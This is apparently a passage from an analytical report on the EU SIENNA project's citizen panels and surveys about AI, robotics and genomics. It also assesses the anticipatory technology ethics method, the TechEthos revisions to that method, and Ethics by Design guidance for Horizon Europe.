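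Recruiters looked for a mix of ages, occupations and education levels. They also reserved at least ten places on each panel for people the technologies might disadvantage, such as people with disabilities or chronic illnesses, people over seventy and some immigrants. Payments to participants ranged from 300 zlotys (about 70 euros) in Poland to 200 euros in France. These payments probably brought in people who would never have come to a stakeholder workshop.

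Discussion participants in all five countries were fairly comfortable with AI and robots as long as people kept control of them. They welcomed machines for dull, dangerous or very precise work, but disliked robots that looked human or were meant to provide affection. They worried that human-like robots would confuse children and replace human contact, which may help explain why 52% of survey respondents opposed such robots.

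Participants at first thought a machine might have an advantage over a human judge in court because it has no emotional bias. On reflection they wanted a human judge, who could notice remorse or, as one person in Athens put it, take into account that a woman who killed her husband had suffered his abuse. Their preference includes a claim about justice that ethicists can examine and challenge, namely that a fair judge must be able to respond to circumstances nobody wrote into the rules.

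To deal with job losses, participants also suggested a tax on companies that use robots, paid retraining, and quotas for the share of human workers. Participants in Warsaw and Madrid wanted a human to be able to take over from a self-driving car, but some allowed an exception where the car's decision would be safer than a person's. The sample analysis of self-driving cars in SIENNA's method does not cover this exception, although it directly affects who should be responsible for a crash.

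The same 253 people were less familiar with genomics, and SIENNA's *Qualitative research exploring public attitudes to human genomics* (2019) describes their response as cautious and often emotional. They found screening and gene editing easier to accept when these were voluntary, affected only the person who chose them, and offered a solution to a serious illness. They were uneasy about test results that give only a probability of disease, because these might lead to years of anxiety with no treatment at the end. They also objected that parents who edit an embryo would be consenting on behalf of descendants who have no say.

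### What one day could not show

The partners first intended the panels to be deliberative research, in which participants have time to learn about a subject, discuss it and come back after reflection, but there was not enough money or time for this. The guide for moderators still uses the phrase "deep consideration", but SIENNA acknowledges that the sessions produced first reactions to introductory material. The timetable left little time for more. In the AI session, moderators had fifteen minutes to hand out information on AI and discuss its benefits and dangers, then seven and a half minutes to discuss its use by professionals such as bankers, doctors and judges. Participants had another fifteen minutes to give all their ideas for dealing with their concerns.

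The organisers also chose which examples of AI participants reacted to, picking familiar ones to make the subject easier. SIENNA accepts that people might have been less positive if the handouts had dealt with policing, surveillance or social media companies' use of personal data. In a short questionnaire given before and after the day, participants appeared to become more hopeful about AI. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether this came from better understanding, the favourable examples or enjoyment of the day.

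The final analysis left out much of what participants said. To save money, the partners did not have the recordings transcribed. Instead, note-takers wrote down what they heard, a lead moderator in each country condensed the notes into a set template, and Kantar's staff in Britain looked for themes in the five reports. This procedure works for common opinions, but an unusual argument from one person in Athens could easily be lost in three rounds of summarising, even though it might be more useful to an ethicist than a view shared by forty people. The panels also had only about fifty participants per country, all from in or near a big city, so the results cannot show what the French or the Poles in general think, or why one country differs from another.

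The project also missed a chance to use the panels and the survey to inform each other. Kantar ran the panels during or just after the survey fieldwork, so moderators could not ask participants to explain puzzling survey results, and researchers could not use the survey to check how widespread the panels' arguments were.

### What became of the results

The survey reports say that the results "will be consulted" for the ethical frameworks and the codes of conduct, and will be used in a later task on reconciling researchers' needs with citizens' concerns. That is a weak commitment, because a team can consult survey results and still write what it would have written without them. It is also unclear what else the team could have done. If 43% of people want every baby's DNA analysed and 36% don't, someone still has to decide how much weight to give that difference before it can inform a code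 of conduct.

The survey reports carry caveats from some of those involved. Uppsala University wrote the genomics questions and owned the data, but a note on the first page of the genomics report says that the university "cannot take responsibility" for the report. In September 2020, more than a year after Kantar finished the three reports, Brey added a foreword to each. He warns that respondents may not have had time to think, and that the results can inform policy questions but were not meant to answer them.

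The panel report on AI gives conflicting guidance on how to use its findings. In the foreword, SIENNA's researchers say the findings will feed into their proposals for regulation, and they hope policymakers everywhere will take citizens' views into account. A few pages later, the report advises against basing decisions on regulation on what participants said about dealing with their concerns. The later advice is sounder, given those fifteen minutes, but it leaves policymakers with very little to take into account.

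Consulting stakeholders had a much clearer effect on SIENNA's decision to drop its general AI guidelines. The partners made that decision after the European Commission's expert group on AI, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the IEEE (an international association of engineers) had all published their own guidance in 2019. The partners had a definite choice to make, and the stakeholders could say from experience whether another set of principles would help anyone. The surveys and panels were not tied to a decision like this. Asking citizens about draft recommendations, instead of technologies in general, might have allowed their answers to inform one.

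### How much should public opinion count?

Better data would not resolve a disagreement of principle about the role of public opinion. One view is that the public's considered opinion should guide the ethical conclusions themselves. The other is that ethicists should weigh it alongside arguments, rights and expert knowledge.

One argument for letting the public guide the conclusions is that the public bears the consequences. Ethicists know more than most people about moral arguments, but that does not give them the authority to decide how much privacy a society should give up for security. They are also few and often have similar educations, so an intuition that seems obvious to all of them may just be typical of university departments. SIENNA's method particularly needs public guidance because its analysis of self-driving cars described a conflict without providing a premise to resolve it.

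However, a majority can be badly wrong, often at the expense of a minority. If most citizens approved of employers screening workers' genes, workers whose genes counted against them would still have grounds for complaint. People's opinions also change with the wording of a question and the information they have. SIENNA would also have had to specify which public it meant, because support for analysing every baby's DNA averages 43% but ranges from 22% in Germany to 75% in South Africa. Brey's objection to Boenink and her co-authors, that what worries people may not be what ought to worry them, also applies here.

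Both sides can accept that public views matter more for some questions than for others. Asking people is the best way to find out whether they would feel humiliated by a robot carer, since that is partly a fact about them. But a survey can't settle whether a hospital may use such a robot on patients who object, because that is a question about rights. The foreword to the AI panel report points out that citizens will ultimately decide whether to embrace AI and robots, which is a good reason for developers to listen to them. However, people have embraced harmful products before, so public acceptance of a technology doesn't show that it is acceptable.

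Even those who would let public opinion guide ethics mean opinion that people have formed with information and time to reflect. A five-minute telephone survey or a two-hour panel with a handout does not produce opinion of that kind, so SIENNA's 2019 results could only be an input, whether or not public opinion should guide ethics. Their best use was to show the ethicists which concerns they had overlooked or dismissed too quickly, and the reasons panel members gave are more useful for that than the survey percentages.

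### Would longer panels have helped?

SIENNA explains that real deliberation would have required more discussion time and a chance to bring participants back. The European Commission later used this kind of format in 2023 and 2024, when it convened panels of about 150 randomly selected people from all EU member states. Each panel met over three weekends to discuss a single subject. One panel discussed virtual worlds, an emerging technology much like those SIENNA studied, and produced a list of recommendations.

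These panels show that a longer format is feasible across 27 countries and two dozen languages. They also had a definite product, which SIENNA's panels lacked. But even with the extra weekends, the Commission still chose the subjects and could reject the recommendations. Researchers would find it hard to establish whether more time leads people to better moral judgments, because they would need an independent standard of what a better judgment is. They can more easily check whether participants learned the facts and heard the main objections to their own view.

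SIENNA would have struggled to pay for three weekends in each country and an eleven-country survey out of its million euros. Some improvements would have cost much less. Each panel could have spent its day on one technology instead of three, which would have tripled the time for discussion without adding participants. The partners could also have held the panels a few months after the survey, so that participants could discuss its results and a draft recommendation.

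## What later users of the method found

Brey's anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) had a second large trial soon after SIENNA ended, in TechEthos, another Horizon 2020 project, which ran from 2021 to 2023. TechEthos used ATE as its starting point for studying climate engineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by removing carbon dioxide from the air), digital extended reality (which includes virtual reality), and neurotechnologies (which include implants that stimulate the brain to ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease). *From speculation to reality* (Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) describes what went wrong when TechEthos used ATE and proposes changes to the method.

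### The faults TechEthos reported

ATE's three levels (technology, product and application) proved hard to apply consistently. The TechEthos researchers could not always tell how one level related to the next, or what to examine at each, so they struggled to analyse three very different groups of technologies in the same way. Umbrello and colleagues also object that analysts using ATE start from "technologies" without asking who drew the boundaries between them. TechEthos had grouped its technologies with their expected effects on society in mind, and engineers might have grouped them differently.

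The other complaints are that ATE relies too much on experts, makes some foresight activities optional, gives too little detail on time horizons and focuses mainly on harms. An analyst who lists only harms cannot ask whether the people who bear the burdens of a technology also get its benefits.

Some of this criticism fits Brey's 2012 papers better than SIENNA's version. SIENNA set a time horizon at the start, and its study of AI covered benefits such as better medical diagnosis. But Umbrello and colleagues are right that the 2021 method still makes the participation of non-experts optional. They give no example of an analysis that went wrong because of any of these faults, so it is hard to judge how much the faults matter.

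### New levels, with climate engineering as the example

Umbrello and colleagues replace the three levels with a new set and define twelve terms to go with it. They illustrate the levels with climate engineering.

| Level | What the analyst examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | A technology family, whose members share goals or features | Climate engineering, including technologies that remove carbon dioxide |
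| Middle | A technology, made up of related techniques | Carbon capture and storage |
| Low | A technique, its applications and its use cases | Direct air capture, with a solid or a liquid, at a particular industrial site |

At each level the analyst asks about the main goals, the side effects on users and on everyone else, and what could happen if someone used the technology for a different goal. Umbrello and colleagues do not answer these questions for climate engineering, but the answers would differ between levels. At the high level, an analyst might ask whether the hope of removing carbon later will weaken efforts to cut emissions now. For one direct air capture plant, the analyst would ask where its electricity comes from and what burdens it places on its neighbours.

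The new scheme suits climate engineering because it can define a family by a shared goal. SIENNA had reached a similar conclusion after its difficulties with human enhancement. The scheme is less successful at removing ambiguity. Umbrello and colleagues list five levels in one place and reduce them to three in another. They also define an application as carrying out a technique's procedure, and a use case as carrying it out in a particular context. Since people always carry out a procedure in some context, two analysts could still disagree about which level they were working on.

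### Dropping the question of likelihood

Umbrello and colleagues propose a bigger change, which is to drop Brey's instruction to consider how likely each issue is and write several contrasting scenarios instead. They question who considers an issue likely, and on what evidence. Each scenario has to be plausible, meaning that its social, technical, economic and political parts fit together. The analyst then asks which effects different groups would find desirable or undesirable.

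This avoids false precision, but it also removes one of ATE's main ways of deciding which issues to set aside, which makes Nordmann's complaint about wasted ethical concern even harder to answer. Analysts could address the "according to whom" objection and still set priorities by giving a rough estimate and stating who made it and on what evidence.

The revised procedure has six steps. Analysts describe the technology, examine underlying philosophical questions (such as whether people have reason to prefer material reality to virtual reality), and identify the values at stake. They then look for familiar stories behind people's judgments, such as the rich getting richer and the poor getting poorer, and use them to study stakeholders. They finish with questions for designers. For an extended reality system, they might ask who profits from changes in its users' behaviour.

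The revision uses stories because people often cannot state everything behind a moral judgment. Stories may bring out worries that a checklist would miss, but they do not show whether those worries are justified. Brey made the same objection to the scenarios of Boenink and her co-authors. The six steps also do not explain how to settle a conflict between values, so the revision leaves ATE's weakest part unchanged.

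### The TechEthos Anticipatory Ethics Model

Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*, combine the revised ATE with ethical impact assessment and futures studies. Their model has eleven elements, which users may take in a different order or repeat:

1. Describe the technology and its uses.
2. Examine the core beliefs and dilemmas behind the ethical issues.
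3. Identify values and principles, with help from the public.
4. Carry out an impact assessment.
5. Explore alternative futures, possibly by choosing a desirable one and working backwards from it.
6. Study the important stakeholders, including companies in the field.
7. Find out what kind of future the developers have in mind.
8. Stay in contact with developers and repeat the assessment as problems arise.
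9. Write questions for designers.
10. Check at set times whether the exercise has had any effect.
11. Compare the arguments for using the technology with those for not using it.

Elements 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 come almost unchanged from the revised ATE. Exploring alternative futures replaces the analysis of stories. ATE's levels remain only as a reminder to describe the technology as well as its applications.

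Later users of the method mainly added more contact with people outside the research team. TechEthos designed a game about values and played it with citizens at science engagement organisations in Austria, the Czech Republic, Romania, Serbia, Spain and Sweden. It also consulted under-represented groups. Bhalla and colleagues recommend this kind of exercise for identifying values, along with a continuing dialogue with developers. Their advice on studying stakeholders is less demanding. For example, they suggest finding companies on LinkedIn and reviewing their websites and videos, which would mostly show what the companies want the public to believe.

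The last element corrects ATE's focus on harm, because refusing a useful technology can also hurt people. However, both examples Bhalla and colleagues give favour using the technology. One is that the world would suffer more harm without carbon dioxide removal than with it. An analyst would also need the opposing argument, for instance that relying on future removal could delay emissions cuts.

Nobody had tested the model when Bhalla and colleagues published it. They say that no company or other organisation had adopted it and that they do not know how effective it is. They drew on the game, the expert interviews and the scenarios to build the model, not to test it. Element 10, which involves checking whether developers have changed their practices, would provide a test.

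### How independent were these users?

TechEthos was closely connected to SIENNA. In *Sustainability plan*, a SIENNA report on how the project's work would continue, Rodrigues, Resseguier and colleagues (2021) list TechEthos among the new projects that came out of SIENNA's partnerships. They announced that TechEthos would use SIENNA's method, and representatives of the two projects met in February 2021 to discuss it. In June, Polo (2021) promised in *Adopting Ethics by Design*, on the TechEthos website, that TechEthos would "carry forward the work begun in the SIENNA project".

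The people involved in SIENNA and TechEthos also overlap. Anaïs Resseguier, who worked at Trilateral Research, helped write both SIENNA's sustainability plan and the TechEthos critique of ATE. Brey commented on a draft of that critique. Laurence Brooks, one of the four people behind the TechEthos model, had reviewed the AI guidance that Brey co-wrote for the European Commission.

If anything, these connections make the criticism more credible, because people who wanted the method to succeed had little reason to exaggerate its faults. But the connections weaken TechEthos as evidence in ATE's favour, since the project did not start from a neutral comparison of methods and no second team analysed the same technologies in a different way. Nordmann and Grunwald wrote independently of both projects, but their arguments are about speculation in general and do not draw on experience of using ATE.

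### Ethics by Design in Commission guidance

SIENNA's most widely adopted product is Ethics by Design for AI, a procedure for building ethical requirements into a system during development. The EU project SHERPA produced the first version, and SIENNA improved it. Dainow and Brey (2021) then adapted it in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* for researchers applying for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that followed Horizon 2020.

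The procedure starts from six principles: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability. Developers turn each into requirements for their system, and then into tasks for each phase of development. Transparency, for example, requires that users know they are dealing with an AI system. The developers of a chatbot would add this requirement to the specification, design a notice, build it, and test whether users understand that they are not talking to a person.

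Some objections to Ethics by Design are that its list of values is fixed, that it leaves limited room for discovering new issues, and that it takes too much work. Its designers reply that there is broad international agreement on the six values and that developers may add others. They separate routine issues, such as biased data, from special ones, which they would leave to an early ethical assessment, preferably with an ethicist. They also argue that a project that takes several person-years has time for some weeks of work on ethics.

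The second reply means accepting that Ethics by Design handles problems people already know about and depends on another method to find the rest. Ethics by Design also involves little of the forecasting that defines ATE, and Dainow and Brey take its principles largely from the Commission's expert group on AI. The success of Ethics by Design is therefore weak evidence that anticipatory ethics works.

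The guidance dates from November 2021. It is voluntary and states that it "does not constitute official EU guidance", although the Commission requested it. In October 2025 the published copy was still version 1.0, and its privacy section still contained two drafting comments, including one about whether to add requirements on data trusts.

Applicants were still hearing about the method in 2026. Fernandez-Ranada's presentation *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (March 2026) names Ethics by Design as a way for AI projects to deal with possible discrimination. A month later, the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) recommended Ethics by Design for complex projects in general, including research on organoids (miniature tissues grown from cells). The guide uses the term broadly enough to include obtaining ethics approvals on time, which careful researchers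 already do. Outside research funding, AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) aligns its definition with the one in the 2021 guidance.

### The guidance on human enhancement

The second product, *Ethical Guidance for Research with a Potential for Human Enhancement* (Erden and Brey, 2021), has received less attention. It was also written for Horizon Europe's ethics review. Erden and Brey ask researchers whether their project aims to raise human abilities above typical levels, and whether anyone could use its results for that purpose without much further research. A cochlear implant meant to restore hearing would count if changing its settings let users hear sounds beyond the human range.

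Researchers who answer yes to either question should identify enhancement as an issue in their proposal, carry out a full assessment when the project starts, update it as the work proceeds, and keep a record. The second screening question keeps more of ATE than Ethics by Design does, because answering it requires researchers to look beyond the intended product to other uses.

Erden and Brey list SIENNA's survey and citizen panels on enhancement among their background sources, but they base their main values on philosophical ethics, human rights documents and relevance to enhancement. It is therefore unclear what difference the public's answers made.

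The document states that it reflects only its authors' views. According to Rodrigues and colleagues' plan, Commission staff passed it on to colleagues, and it went to an online community of more than 700 experts. It has a weaker place in the application process than the AI guidance. The list of ethics issues that Fernandez-Ranada presented in March 2026 has nine categories, including AI but not human enhancement. Applicants would have to raise human enhancement under a heading such as "humans" or "other ethics issues", which they may not think to do.

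### What adoption can show

Official use shows that Commission staff found the material suitable for applicants and that it was ready when they needed material on AI for Horizon Europe, but not that funded projects produced better systems. Applicants have an incentive to mention a recommended method, and promising to use it takes little effort. Later ethics checks could reveal whether they kept the promise, but the University of Ljubljana explains that these checks rely on information from the projects themselves.

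Bhalla and colleagues blur this distinction when they discuss ethical impact assessment. They note that SATORI's version became a pre-standard (a document agreed at a workshop of the European standards body CEN) and say this "reinforces the effectiveness" of the approach. The pre-standard shows that the workshop's participants approved of the approach, but they could have approved of it without evidence that it had prevented any harm.

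Citations are even weaker evidence. The 2021 sustainability plan lists 22 publications and other items that cite or use SIENNA's work. Ten cite one of two journal articles on the ethics and law of AI, and two are reports by the sister project SHERPA, with SIENNA's Rowena Rodrigues as first author. None cites the final version of the general method, which was then only a few months old.

The plan comes closer to showing an effect on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. SIENNA commented on a draft in 2020, and the next version contained several changes it had asked for, including a principle of doing no harm. But the consultation was public and "do no harm" is a familiar idea in ethics, so others may well have asked for it too.

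None of these sources measures an effect on research or products. Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021) piloted training materials on Ethics by Design with researchers and Commission staff. The pilot shows that the method is teachable, but not what participants did differently afterwards. Umbrello and colleagues call for empirical evaluation of their revised ATE as a next step.

Such a study would be feasible. Two teams could analyse the same technology separately, one with ATE and one with an ordinary literature review, and outside experts could compare the results without knowing which team had produced which. For Ethics by Design, a funder could offer training and support to a random half of its AI projects and later have auditors check all the projects for biased data or missing user notices. These studies could show whether the method finds or prevents more problems, though they would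 not prove that it leads to the right moral conclusions.

### A short list of technologies

SIENNA and TechEthos together covered six fields, but this trial of the method was less broad than it sounds, because neurotechnology overlaps with human enhancement and the two projects used different versions. SIENNA did most of its work with the six-step version of 2018, and TechEthos changed ATE during the project. Brey and colleagues give only one example of the final seven-step version, on self-driving cars, and it skips two of the three levels.

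SIENNA and TechEthos both picked technologies because they expected them to have a large impact on society, so an analyst was almost certain to find serious ethical issues in every one. A method that led analysts to overstate ethical problems would have looked just as successful. Testing the method on a few unremarkable technologies, or on old ones whose effects are now known, would show whether analysts using it can also recognise when there is little to worry about.
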